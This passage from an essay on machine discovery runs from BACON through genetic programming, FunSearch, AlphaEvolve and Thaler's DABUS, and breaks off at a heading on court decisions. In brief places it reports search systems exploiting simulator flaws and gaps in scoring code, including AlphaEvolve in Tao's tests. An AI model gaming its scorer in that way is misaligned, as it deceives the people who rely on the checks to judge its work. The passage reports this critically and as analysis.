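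Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) also used Kepler as an example in their objection to inputs prepared in hindsight. He had many kinds of data and many ways to read them, and he spent years trying to match the planets' orbits to regular solids and musical harmonies. Chalmers and his co-authors also rejected the defence that a separate module could prepare the data for BACON, because they thought that deciding how to see a problem cannot be separated from thinking about it, even in principle.

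Simon already had some evidence on the other side. He and Yulin Qin gave 14 people Kepler's distances and periods as two unlabelled columns of numbers, without saying where they came from. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990) reports that four found the law and a fifth came close. An earlier report (1989) says their rules of thumb resembled BACON's. This is good evidence that BACON searches a table roughly as people do, but the result also supports the critics. Kepler had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618, while four of the 14 people found it in a laboratory session when given the right two columns. Most of Kepler's difficulty must therefore have been in arriving at those columns.

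By the late 1990s Langley had largely accepted this. He listed the points at which people shape a discovery program's results, and he advised users to intervene more. He also named seven new results that people had reached with the help of discovery programs and published in scientific journals.

### Laws from a pendulum

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a system in *Science* that derived equations from motion-tracking data on pendulums and oscillators. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) places it in a line of work that began with BACON and included programs that searched for differential equations. Schmidt and Lipson's system evolved its formulas by genetic programming instead of building them with BACON's three rules, and it looked for quantities that stay the same while the object moves. The best known of these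 is the total energy, which physicists express as a function called the Hamiltonian. A related function, the Lagrangian, is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy.

Constancy alone is a poor test of a law, because sin²x + cos²x equals 1 however the pendulum moves. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula by how well it predicted the way two measured variables change relative to each other. They wrote that the program had found Hamiltonians, Lagrangians and other laws "without any prior knowledge about physics".

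Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, dispute this. They first show that the score for larger systems, as printed, can't work. Write r for the observed rate dx/dy, and a and b for the rates at which a candidate formula f changes with x and with y. The printed prediction is

(b + a·r) / (a + b/r)

Multiplying top and bottom by r gives r(b + a·r) / (a·r + b), which equals r. The prediction therefore always equals the observation, and every formula gets a perfect score. In a test on Schmidt and Lipson's own oscillator data, the score was flat, as the algebra implies.

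The program did find sensible equations, so it must have used some other score. Hillar and Sommer reconstruct a likely one. For a position x with velocity v and acceleration v′, it rewards formulas for which

v′·b + v·a = 0

where a and b are now the rates of change of f with x and v. The Hamiltonian satisfies this equation because of Hamilton's equations of motion. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the condition becomes Newton's second law for ordinary kinetic energy. Either way, they argue, the score already contained the physics. Their reconstruction also explains a failure: the double pendulum has a more complicated kinetic energy, and Schmidt and Lipson's program found its Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian.

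The objection is strong for the minus sign and somewhat weaker for the plus sign. With one moving part, the plus version says only that f does not change over time, which is what "conserved" means. With several parts, it requires the terms for each part to cancel separately, which does come from mechanics. People also chose to describe the pendulum by its angles and angular speeds, and *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the search was limited to a hand-picked set of functions. "Without any prior knowledge" was therefore too strong, though the program still had to find the formula for each device.

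*Science* rejected the comment, so the journal never printed it with a reply from Schmidt and Lipson. The claim kept circulating without the objection. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, a 2023 review, repeats that the algorithm worked without prior knowledge of physics, kinematics or geometry.

### Hiding the law

For years, researchers mostly tested equation search on famous equations. In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark reported that their program AI Feynman found all 100 equations in a set from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, whereas earlier software found 71. This kind of test is reasonable for a program that is given only numbers, but nearly useless for a large language model, which may recall the answer.

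Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, measured how much recognition and context matter. They turned 97 physics problems into simulations in which a model could choose values, see the result, and propose an equation, with a limit of 100 experiments. They then removed information in stages. The scores are the percentage of problems for which the model found the correct equation:

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
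|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 63 | 23 |
| No description of the situation | 49 | 41 | 21 |
| No description of the variables either | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Variable names replaced by codes as well | 31 | 28 | 12 |

All three models lost about half their successes. The drop shouldn't all be attributed to lost memory, since a physicist who knows that the apparatus is a pendulum can also work out the equation by legitimate reasoning. The last step is the closest to BACON's task, and the two better models still solved more than a quarter of the problems there. On problems with ten or more variables, they succeeded only when they had all the information. Chen and colleagues also found problems that a model solved with less information and failed with more. These are 2025 models, and current ones would very probably score higher.

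Other tests change the law itself. LLM-SRBench, from 2025, rewrites some familiar physics equations in unusual forms and adds invented ones, and the best system tested found the right equation for 31.5% of the problems. NewtonBench, from the same year, alters known laws and has the model run simulated experiments to find the new version. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, a model that recited Newton's law would get the wrong answer. Strong models recovered many of the simpler altered laws, but their accuracy fell steeply when the equations became more complicated or the measurements noisier. Success on such a test is better evidence that a system can discover laws than BACON's rediscoveries are, because neither the designers' textbooks nor the training data contain the answer.

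### Formulas that scientists use

No law found by equation search has the scientific standing of Boyle's or Kepler's, partly because a formula needs more than a good fit. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, roughly follow 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This rule, the Titius–Bode law, fitted the known planets and also matched Uranus and Ceres, which were discovered later. But it missed Neptune by 29%, and nobody has derived it from an accepted theory. Kepler's third law, which says that D³/P² is the same for every planet, seemed no better founded in 1618. Newton later derived it from gravity and corrected it, since D³/P² depends slightly on the planet's own mass and is about 0.1% higher for Jupiter. BACON's tolerance for noise would have hidden a difference that small.

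Scientists also use equation search for more modest purposes, most often to replace a slow calculation with a short formula. In 2024 Deaglan Bartlett and colleagues used it to find a compact formula for how matter clusters at different scales in the universe, accurate to a fraction of a percent. Existing theory already gave the answer, so the formula only makes it faster to calculate. Digvijay Wadekar and colleagues came closer to finding a new law in 2023, with a correction to the formula astronomers use to estimate the masses of galaxy clusters from their hot gas. The correction reduced the scatter in the estimates for large clusters by 20 to 30%. But they found it in simulated clusters, so how well it works on real ones depends on how accurately the simulations treat the gas.

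## Genetic programming as an invention machine

Genetic programming, the method behind Schmidt and Lipson's pendulum equations, makes random changes to a large population of programs, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats the process. John Koza of Stanford University developed it from the late 1980s and called it an "invention machine" because it produced circuits, controllers and lenses that matched patented ones.

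Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces the idea of evolving programs to Alan Turing. In 1948, before computers could do this, Turing named evolutionary search as one of three routes to machine intelligence. The other two were search guided by logic, later used in the Logic Theorist, and stored knowledge, later used in expert systems. In 1975 John Holland extended evolutionary search with a population of candidates that exchange parts.

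### Breeding programs

Genetic programming represents each program as a tree. The formula x × (x + 2), for example, has × at the top, with x on one branch and + on the other, and the + has branches of its own for x and 2. A person first chooses the ingredients (here x, whole numbers, + and ×) and a fitness measure, which scores how well a program does its job. The computer then takes over:

1. It fills the population with random trees.
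2. It runs every program and scores it.
3. It picks parents at random, favouring those with better scores.
4. It makes the next generation by copying some parents unchanged, by crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another, and by mutation, which replaces a random branch with a new one.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a program is good enough or time runs out.

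Suppose the right formula is x² + 2x, and the computer has only its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 3, 8 and 15. The score is the total error, so lower is better. A first generation of four programs might look like this:

| Program | Values | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 16 |
| x × x | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 12 |
| x + x | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 20 |

A mutation could turn x + x into x + (x × x), which cuts the error from 14 to 6. A crossover could replace one x in x × x with the whole of x + 2, giving x × (x + 2), the exact formula. The trees for x × x and x + 2 each have three swap points, so there are nine possible swaps, and two of them give the exact formula.

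Real problems need much larger trees, and most swaps make a tree worse, so the populations have to be very large. Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones (2005), in *Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming*, used a population of about 75,000 candidate lenses. Crossover, changes to a number, and switches to a similar type of glass each produced 30% of every new generation.

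### Growing a circuit

Koza's group designed circuits by evolving trees of building instructions. One early target was a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. It had to pass everything below 1,000 hertz and block everything above 2,000.

1. People drew a tiny starting circuit with a signal source, a load where the output appears, and a wire that the program may change.
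2. The functions in the tree act on that wire. Some replace it with a component of a given size, such as a capacitor. Others split it in two or connect it to another point, such as ground. Functions lower in the tree then act on the new wires.
3. The program lists the finished circuit's components and connections and passes the list to SPICE, the standard circuit simulator.
4. SPICE calculates the output voltage at 101 frequencies. The fitness measure adds up the gaps between these voltages and the desired ones, and counts unacceptable gaps more heavily.

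The best circuit in the first random generation had a single capacitor, which leaked some of the signal to ground. Capacitors conduct high frequencies better than low ones, so this filtered the signal a little. Even a well-chosen capacitor in that position would make a very poor filter, letting through about 82% of the voltage at 1,000 hertz and 58% at 2,000. But the circuit still did better than the other random ones, so selection could build on it. The final circuit was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor in the signal's path. George Campbell of AT&T had patented this design in 1917.

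Koza emphasises how little his group had to tell the program. The building functions correspond to the parts lists that engineers already use, and the lens program used the standard table for describing a lens, with no rules of thumb about optical design. This is a fair point, since DENDRAL's rules took thousands of hours of work with chemists. But people also put a lot of knowledge into the fitness measure and the simulator, which contains the physics of every component.

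### Eight ways to compete with people

Koza wanted a standard of success that did not depend on AI researchers' own opinion. His group called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria. In 2004 these became the rules of the Humies, an annual prize for results from evolutionary methods. The table paraphrases the criteria. The counts come from *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014), which covers the first 42 winners. The last column gives the stricter rules the organisers adopted in 2026, according to the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*.

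| The result... | Winners that met it, 2004–2013 | Rule since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or improves on a patented invention, or would be patentable now | 10 | Must be patentable now |
| Equals or beats one that a journal once published as new | 20 | Dropped |
| Equals or beats one in a database that experts maintain | 8 | Dropped |
| Is publishable as a new scientific result | 29 | A peer-reviewed journal must have published it |
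| Equals or beats the latest in a series of human solutions to an old problem | 25 | Must beat it, and the problem must be hard |
| Equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when it was new | 25 | Dropped |
| Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 | Now part of the rule on old problems |
| Holds its own in a contest with people or their programs, or wins it | 9 | Must win |

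By the end of 2003 Koza listed 36 human-competitive results from genetic programming, 21 of which matched earlier patents. Eleven of those fell within the patent's claims, so they would have infringed it while it was in force, and ten did the same job with a different design. Two more results were newly invented controllers, devices that hold a machine at a chosen speed or temperature. They outperformed controllers tuned with rules engineers had used since 1942. Finding them took almost 29 days on 1,000 processors. The US Patent Office granted a patent on them in January 2005, with Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter as the inventors, who, unlike Stephen Thaler, did not ask for the machine to be named.

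### What a matched patent shows

There is a decent case for using old patents as a test. An examiner with no stake in AI had judged each design new, useful and not obvious. The program could not copy the patented design because it had no access to it, and a circuit that didn't work would have failed in the simulator. The matches are therefore better evidence than BACON's rediscoveries, since BACON's designers had often arranged the data to suit the law.

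The differences between the evolved and patented designs also support Koza. His 2010 paper states that most of the matches were novel solutions that did not infringe. It discusses six patents for recent circuits and six for lenses, and only one evolved design in each group infringed. But the recent circuits were also among the 21 matches on the 2003 list, of which 11 infringed, so ten of the 15 older designs infringed. With the lenses included, 15 of the 27 designs did not infringe, which is a narrow majority.

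A more serious problem is that people chose the program's targets. A patent shows that a problem has a solution and that someone thought the solution was worth patenting. Campbell started without knowing whether his problem had a solution or whether a solution would be valuable. Patent examiners also judge an invention against what people knew when the inventor applied. By the 1990s Campbell's ladder filter was in textbooks, so a human engineer could not have patented it either.

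The fitness measure could also carry information from the patent. For the lenses, Koza and colleagues measured how sharply the patented lens reproduced fine detail and used that as the target. The original inventor had to decide what a good eyepiece should do and discover how good one could be. For a 1953 patent by Maximillian Ludewig, the evolved lens was slightly better on eight of nine measures, and its distortion was 2.39%, compared with 2.74% for the patented lens. But the program could choose from a modern catalogue of glass, which Ludewig did not have.

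The lists include the patents that Koza's group matched but not those it tried and failed to match, so nobody can work out a success rate. The two new controllers are better evidence of invention because no earlier design had shown that they were possible, although neither seems to have come into wide use.

### Koza's forecast

Koza expected genetic programming to improve as computers got faster. His group's 2003 book, *Genetic Programming IV*, reported that each tenfold increase in computing had brought more substantial results. The 2010 paper gives the figures for his group and predicts "an increasing flow of human-competitive results", as well as more impressive ones.

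| Computer | Period | Speed (first = 1) | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The fastest computer was 68 times as fast as the Parsytec and produced the same number of results in less than half the time. The link between computing power and results is therefore real but weak. Koza relies more on the quality of the results, which went from toy problems to twentieth-century patents, then to patents issued after 2000, and finally to new inventions. But people decided which problems to run on which machine, and a patent from 2001 is not necessarily harder to match than one from 1934.

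The forecast has no dates or numbers, apart from an illustration. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, an 80-hour run would take 48 minutes after ten years and 48 seconds after twenty. (The second figure should be about 29 seconds.)

The flow of results did increase at first. Koza's list grew from 36 results at the end of 2003 to 76 in the spring of 2010, or about six a year, up from fewer than four a year in the decade before. Over the same six years, computing power would have grown about twentyfold at his assumed rate. Results related to patents grew much more slowly, from 23 in 2003 to 28 in 2008, and the six lenses from Koza's own group are enough to explain that increase.

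The number of Humies awarded each year is roughly fixed, so they can't show whether the flow continued, but they do show which fields the winning work came from. Genetic programming produced 22 of the first 42 winners, in fields from quantum computing to image processing. Only five of the 42 were in electronics, and one of those used genetic programming, to check evolved digital circuits faster. None of the 12 awards from 2024 to 2026 went to an analog circuit, the kind that made Koza's method famous. The 2026 gold award went to AutoNumerics-Zero, which evolves short programs for calculating mathematical functions.

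Kannappan and colleagues also found that many of the winners had built in a great deal of expert knowledge. This doesn't fit the account given by Koza, who had praised genetic programming for its high ratio of artificial to human intelligence, meaning that people put in little and got a lot out. Kannappan and colleagues recommend building in expert knowledge, and suggest asking only whether the machine adds something that matters.

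### Why circuit designers were unmoved

In *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* (2005), McConaghy and Gielen reported that nobody in industry was using genetic programming to choose a circuit's topology, meaning its components and how they connect. They called the evolved circuits a remarkable success for AI, but wrote that analog chip designers would be very surprised to hear this. They were sympathetic critics who had brought circuit-design tools into industrial use and used genetic programming themselves.

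Their main objection was that an evolved circuit might work in the simulator and fail on a chip. The masks for making a chip can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a faulty design means paying again and reaching the market late. Component values vary by 10 to 20% from one chip to another, but by only 1 or 2% between neighbouring components on the same chip. Human designers therefore make a circuit's behaviour depend on the ratios between component values. If two resistors are both 15% too large, the ratio between them is unchanged. Evolution does not select for this technique unless the fitness measure includes the variation.

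The SPICE simulator also caused trouble because it is inaccurate under some conditions. Experienced designers avoid these conditions, but a search program drifts towards them if the resulting designs score well, much as EURISKO's H59 was credited with other rules' discoveries. McConaghy and Gielen call such designs "cheats". One example is a circuit full of long, narrow transistors that nobody could sensibly build. Noticing each cheat, ruling it out and rerunning the search takes time, and a search over all topologies allows far more cheats than one that only adjusts component sizes.

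Proper testing would also take far too long. They considered a run with these requirements:

- 100 million candidate circuits, typical for a hard problem
- 8 combinations of temperature, supply voltage and load
- 10 random samples of manufacturing variation, which they thought optimistic
- 1 minute per simulation, or 10 minutes once the physical layout is included

That comes to 80 billion minutes, or about 152 years on 1,000 computers. Faster computers would not necessarily help, because as Moore's law advances, each generation of chips is also harder to simulate. McConaghy and Gielen called this problem "Anti-Mooreware". Modelling electrical noise in the silicon, a growing concern at the time, took 120 times as long as their one-minute simulation. This was a direct objection to Koza's forecast, made five years before he repeated the forecast. His 2010 paper assumes that the problem stays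 the same size while computers speed up.

By 2004 Koza's group had begun to respond by testing circuits under several operating conditions and using an industrial vendor's test set-ups, though it still modelled manufacturing variation only roughly. McConaghy himself later evolved circuits from a library of building blocks that designers already trusted, which made the results easier to believe by restricting what the program could invent.

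### Evolved hardware after 2005

Research on evolving physical hardware lost momentum at about this time. In the field's best-known experiment, in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a reprogrammable chip to evolve a circuit that could tell two tones apart. But the circuit was sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip, and it stopped working properly without certain parts that had no visible connection to the rest. In 2006 a conference on "adaptive" hardware replaced the NASA/DoD Conference on Evolvable Hardware. In a 2011 review, Pauline Haddow and Andy Tyrrell still treated scaling up to larger circuits as a central problem.

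Antennas were an exception. A NASA group evolved one for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, and it flew in March 2006. An antenna is a much easier case than an analog chip because it is a bent piece of wire, the simulator is reliable, and engineers can build one cheaply and measure it before launch.

Research on automatic topology design has revived since about 2023, mostly using neural networks instead of evolution. AnalogGenie, published in 2025, generates new circuit topologies after training on more than 3,000 existing ones. A Princeton group led by Kaushik Sengupta has used deep learning to design radio-frequency circuits with shapes an engineer would be unlikely to draw, and has built and measured some of them. Commercial tools for ordinary analog chips mostly choose component sizes and check variation after a person has picked the topology. Manufacturers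 have probably not yet mass-produced an analog chip with a machine-invented topology, though they would have little reason to announce one.

### A language model makes the changes

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses the same evolutionary loop but has a language model write the new programs.

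1. A person writes a scorer and a program skeleton that is complete except for one short function.
2. The system picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring high scores, and asks the model to write the next version.
3. It runs the new version, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score.
4. Several populations evolve separately. Every four hours the system wipes out the worse half and restarts each from a good program in one of the others.

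FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and the goal is to choose as many points as possible. The skeleton adds points one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any that would complete a line. The model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

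Unlike Koza's lists, the paper reports how many attempts this took. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, so a team that made ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of seeing the result. People also contributed to the next step. They read one of the evolved programs, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the known lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202, still far below the upper limit of 2.756.

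FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On one simulated set of 100,000 items, the evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 3.79% for the standard "best fit" rule. On the smallest standard benchmark the gain was modest, with the excess falling from 5.81% to 5.30%. A 2025 study by Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart found that most such rules did poorly on a wider range of problems, where simple existing rules did better. The evolved rules had specialised in the kind of data they were scored on.

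### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, can change whole files of code, whereas FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines. It also lets a single test run for hours and gives the model much more background on the problem. The team tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. These figures are unusually informative, although the team chose the problems.

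The result that drew most attention was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that needs no complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to large matrices, a 48-multiplication method takes about n^2.79 steps instead of n^2.81. Neither is close to the best theoretical methods, so the result is of interest for the 4 × 4 case itself.

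Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. It found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and it simplified an arithmetic circuit in one of the company's AI chips. The circuit work is close to what Koza had in mind, but the circuit is digital, so engineers can check that the new version gives the same outputs as the old one. That removes most of McConaghy and Gielen's worries. The improvement to the circuit was small, and the standard design software would have made the same change later.

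At first outsiders could not check much of this. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, noted that nobody outside Google could yet use or study AlphaEvolve. Others soon built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports improved records from using an open imitation to search for matrices that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service.

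People still supply the starting code and the scorer, as they did for Koza. Both Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, leave these to the user. In mathematics, the scorer may not be enough. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says a result needs either a computer-checkable proof or certification by an expert.

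In 2025 Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was very good at exploiting gaps in the scoring code. They had to rewrite some of the scorers to close the loopholes, just as earlier circuit designers had to add constraints.

### Was Koza right?

There is a good argument that Koza had the right method and lacked only a better source of variation. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep a population, favour high scorers, combine parents and run separate islands, all standard in genetic programming by the 1990s. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept that FunSearch can be seen as genetic programming with a language model doing the mutation and crossover. Koza also described the right kind of problem, expecting success where the objective is clear, a good simulator exists, an approximate answer will do and small improvements are valuable. Data-centre scheduling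 meets all four conditions.

Ablations, tests that remove parts of these systems, suggest that the loop is partly responsible for their results. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. CodeEvolve, based on its own ablations, attributes its results to the components working together rather than to any one of them. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) suggests the loop helps because a language model is much more reliable at improving working code than at writing something from scratch.

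Ablations of the two DeepMind systems also show that the choice of model mattered more for AlphaEvolve than for FunSearch. FunSearch's results depended little on the model, provided it had been trained on enough code, and larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve improved with better models, and it needed thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. The difference probably arises because almost any competent model can suggest a plausible ten-line function, while improving hundreds of lines takes more understanding. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that even a good model could produce too few useful ideas. On one task, 100 rounds of evolution raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the system did clearly better when its designers had it search the scientific literature first.

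The history since 2003 points more strongly to the language model. Koza forecast that the same loop would produce more and better inventions as computers got faster. At his assumed rate, computing power would have grown about 10,000-fold in the twenty years to 2023, but genetic programming remained a useful method with a modest output. Replacing random changes with a language model's suggestions produced new mathematical results almost immediately. Random crossover made changes without any information about which were sensible, and Koza planned to make up for this with more attempts. Most of the difficulty was knowing what to try next, and that knowledge came from the code and text that people had already written, a source he had not counted on.

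The loop may be the less durable part. The single agents behind most of OpenAI's October 2026 results worked without an evolving population. They still try ideas and drop the ones that fail, but they do so while reasoning about the problem. They can also work on proofs, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues had considered beyond FunSearch's reach because a half-finished proof is hard to score.

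## Thaler's Creativity Machine and DABUS

In 2018 Stephen Thaler, a physicist in St Louis, Missouri, applied for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon. Koza and his colleagues had put their own names on the patent for two new controllers designed by genetic programming, but Thaler refused to do this and then told patent offices that the only inventor was DABUS, a system of neural networks he had built. Since the mid-1990s he had credited an earlier system, the Creativity Machine, with thousands of tunes, new materials and the design of a toothbrush.

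### Noise and a critic

Thaler got the idea from damaging networks. In the late 1980s he trained one on the words of Christmas carols, then began cutting its connections. At first it still produced the carols. As he cut more, it produced new lines, including one about all men going to "good earth" in an eternal silent night. *IEI History*, a timeline from his company, Imagination Engines, dates the experiment to 1988. *The Machine That Invents*, a newspaper profile by Hesman (2004), dates it to 1989 and words the line slightly differently.

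A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. After small random changes to the weights, it still tends to produce things it has seen, but larger changes make it blend them. In the patent he filed in 1994, Thaler describes a network trained on pictures of animals, including a cow and a bird, that produces a flying cow after larger changes. Most blends are useless, so he added a second network to rate them.

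A related patent with the same title, Google Patents' *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information*, explains how the pair made music:

1. Thaler trained the first network on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", "Daisy" and "Mary Had a Little Lamb", so that each note led to the next.
2. He then fed it random numbers, including in the inputs that told it which song to play. It jumped between the songs and mixed them.
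3. The second network scored the last four notes from 0 to 10.
4. The program played and saved anything that scored above 8.

In the patent, Thaler calls this "totally autonomous". That fairly describes steps 2 to 4, which ran without anyone listening, but the second network had learned its scores from people. Thaler's program generated short sequences of notes, which human listeners rated. He added real melodies with a score of 10 and random noise with a score of 0. The machine therefore judged new tunes by the listeners' taste. For a coffee mug, people likewise rated random profiles for beauty and usefulness.

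The second network may not have learned that taste well. In another version, it had 20 inputs, 10 middle units and one output, which normally means 221 adjustable numbers. Thaler trained it on about 170 examples: 20 popular themes, 50 pieces of noise and about 100 tunes that people had rated. A network with more adjustable numbers than examples can often memorise the examples without learning anything general about melody.

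The car designer in the same patent had a different weakness. Its first network turned a wish list, such as at least 30 miles per gallon for no more than $25,000, into a specification, and its second network predicted how a car with that specification would perform. Thaler increased the noise to get a more radical car. But networks usually predict least accurately for cases unlike their training data, so the ratings were least reliable for the most original designs. A simulator like the one Koza used for circuits has much less of this problem because it calculates from physical laws.

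### The toothbrush

The Creativity Machine's best-known product is the Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush, whose bristles slant in opposite directions. Hesman reported that a "brainstorming" session between two networks had produced the idea of crossing the bristles. Gillette, which owned Oral-B, hired Thaler. In the magazine profile *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, Weber describes seeing a contract under which a Creativity Machine helped to devise the brush. His account is good evidence that Thaler took part, but it doesn't show what his networks proposed or how much of it Gillette used.

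Oral-B's account of the CrossAction design doesn't mention a neural network. Cugini and Warren (2006), in *The Oral-B CrossAction Manual Toothbrush*, describe experiments with brushing robots, which showed that bristles reach furthest between the teeth when the brush changes direction. The researchers guessed that bristles angled in the direction of travel would do better. Angles of up to 12 degrees from vertical made little difference, but larger ones did, and the final brush used 16 degrees. Salon's *Deep, active penetration* (2000) reports that the whole project took three years and cost $72 million. A Gillette patent that fits the design, *Toothbrush* by Beals, Wong-Paredes and colleagues (2001), names five human inventors.

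Gillette's silence about Thaler proves little, since the company had no reason to advertise a contractor and could not have listed a machine as an inventor on the patent. A bigger problem for the claim about crossed bristles is that they were not new, even if the networks suggested them. Beals and colleagues acknowledge that brushes with some tufts leaning towards the handle and others leaning away from it already existed. An older patent, listed as RPX's *Toothbrush*, covers rows of tufts that slant towards each other and cross.

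Whether Thaler could have influenced the toothbrush's basic design also depends on when he started. His company, Imagination Engines, puts the design exercise in 1996 on one page, but its timeline lists the toothbrush as its first contract in an entry for August 1997. According to Packaging World's *Technology 'inches' forward at Oral-B*, the brush reached shops around the start of 1999 after a three-year project. Thaler could have influenced the basic design in 1996, but by August 1997 Oral-B had been working on the brush for well over a year, and Gillette was three months from filing the first version of its patent application.

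Thaler's later description is the most believable. He writes that the problem was "already half solved", since people had been putting bristles on handles for centuries, and that the machine varied the number, grouping, angle and stiffness of the bristles. This would have been useful engineering, much like Koza's adjustments to known lenses, without the machine having invented the toothbrush. Clinical trials found that the brush removed more plaque than most of its rivals, which supports the design but doesn't show who or what was responsible for it.

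### The tunes

In 1995 a Creativity Machine trained on hit songs from the previous 30 years produced 11,000 short tunes, which Thaler copyrighted. He told Hesman that some were good and that others were the musical equivalent of a painting of dogs playing poker. Listening to them all at ten seconds each would take more than 30 hours. Without a count of the good ones, we can't tell whether the second network was useful for evaluating tunes.

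In 2007 the company released *Song of the Neurons*, which it called the first totally machine-generated album. According to its timeline, the system learned by watching Thaler's facial expressions as it played him candidate melodies. Soho the Dog, a music blog, objected in *the merry go round broke down* (2007) that the machine was throwing "sonic spaghetti" at Thaler's ear and noting what stuck. The blogger was right about Thaler's role. His expressions took the place of the automatic checker, so his taste shaped every track, even though he wrote none of the notes.

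### What DABUS adds

Thaler describes DABUS as a large collection of small networks, each holding a memory, such as a word, an image or a sound. Noise makes the networks connect and disconnect. A chain of connected networks represents an idea, and further links represent its consequences. If a chain reaches a "hot button", a network that stands for something important, the system strengthens the whole chain. Otherwise, the chain fades. His example is a toothbrush invented from scratch: hog whiskers embedded in a bamboo stalk scrape the teeth, which removes food, which limits bacteria, which prevents decay.

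The company's pages differ on how much DABUS departs from the Creativity Machine. One calls it "an altogether different proposition," with no separate generator and critic, while the timeline calls it a Creativity Machine on an exceptionally large scale.

When Weber visited, DABUS was four computer towers, some screens showing moving red lines, and a camera filming the screens. Thaler had it analysing the stock market, and according to the article, it returned 1% a day in simulated trades. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $12,000 in a year of trading. Any system that could do this would soon make its owner rich, but Thaler told Weber that his AIs were not earning enough to keep him and his wife comfortable. So either the simulation left out something important, such as trading costs, or the reported return came from a selected run of good days.

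Weber quotes DABUS's output for the food container, which begins "Food drink in fractal bottle" and goes on to mention a larger surface, faster heat transfer and convenience. A fractal has similar detail at many scales, so a fractal wall does have more surface, which does speed up heating. The patent application contains much more than this, including a flexible wall whose bulges and pits let several containers lock together, so somebody had to develop the phrase into a design. Human inventors also rely on patent attorneys to work out the details, but they can usually explain what they had in mind.

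The beacon flashes in an irregular rhythm that Thaler associates with the speed of thought and considers hard to ignore. He had drawn on fractals in a 1997 talk about creativity, and in 2014 he had published an equation relating the tempo of the stream of consciousness to how novel its thoughts are. In his statement to the British patent office, he said that DABUS had only general knowledge of the field and no special data relevant to the inventions. Even so, DABUS most likely combined fractals with bottles and beacons because Thaler, who taught it, was interested in fractals.

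Thaler also helped draw out DABUS's ideas. In an IPWatchdog interview, *AI Inventorship*, he insisted that DABUS had received no prompts and had no clear goals, but explained that a person can question it afterwards, using keywords or pictures, to look for ideas that serve a particular purpose. The person asking the questions therefore does some of the selecting. Thaler did not know when DABUS had reached any given idea and thought it might have taken seconds or years. Weber notes that it also produces "a lot of drivel". Without a log of the ideas DABUS formed and the questions it answered, we cannot work out how many of each it took to produce the two inventions.

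Neither invention seems to have gone on sale. A prototype would be cheap to build and test, but it would show only that the container or beacon works. To test whether DABUS conceived the inventions, someone other than Thaler would have to run the system, record everything it produced, and see whether new inventions appeared. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the patent filings, cites a paper by Thaler himself to explain how DABUS invents.

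### What the courts decided

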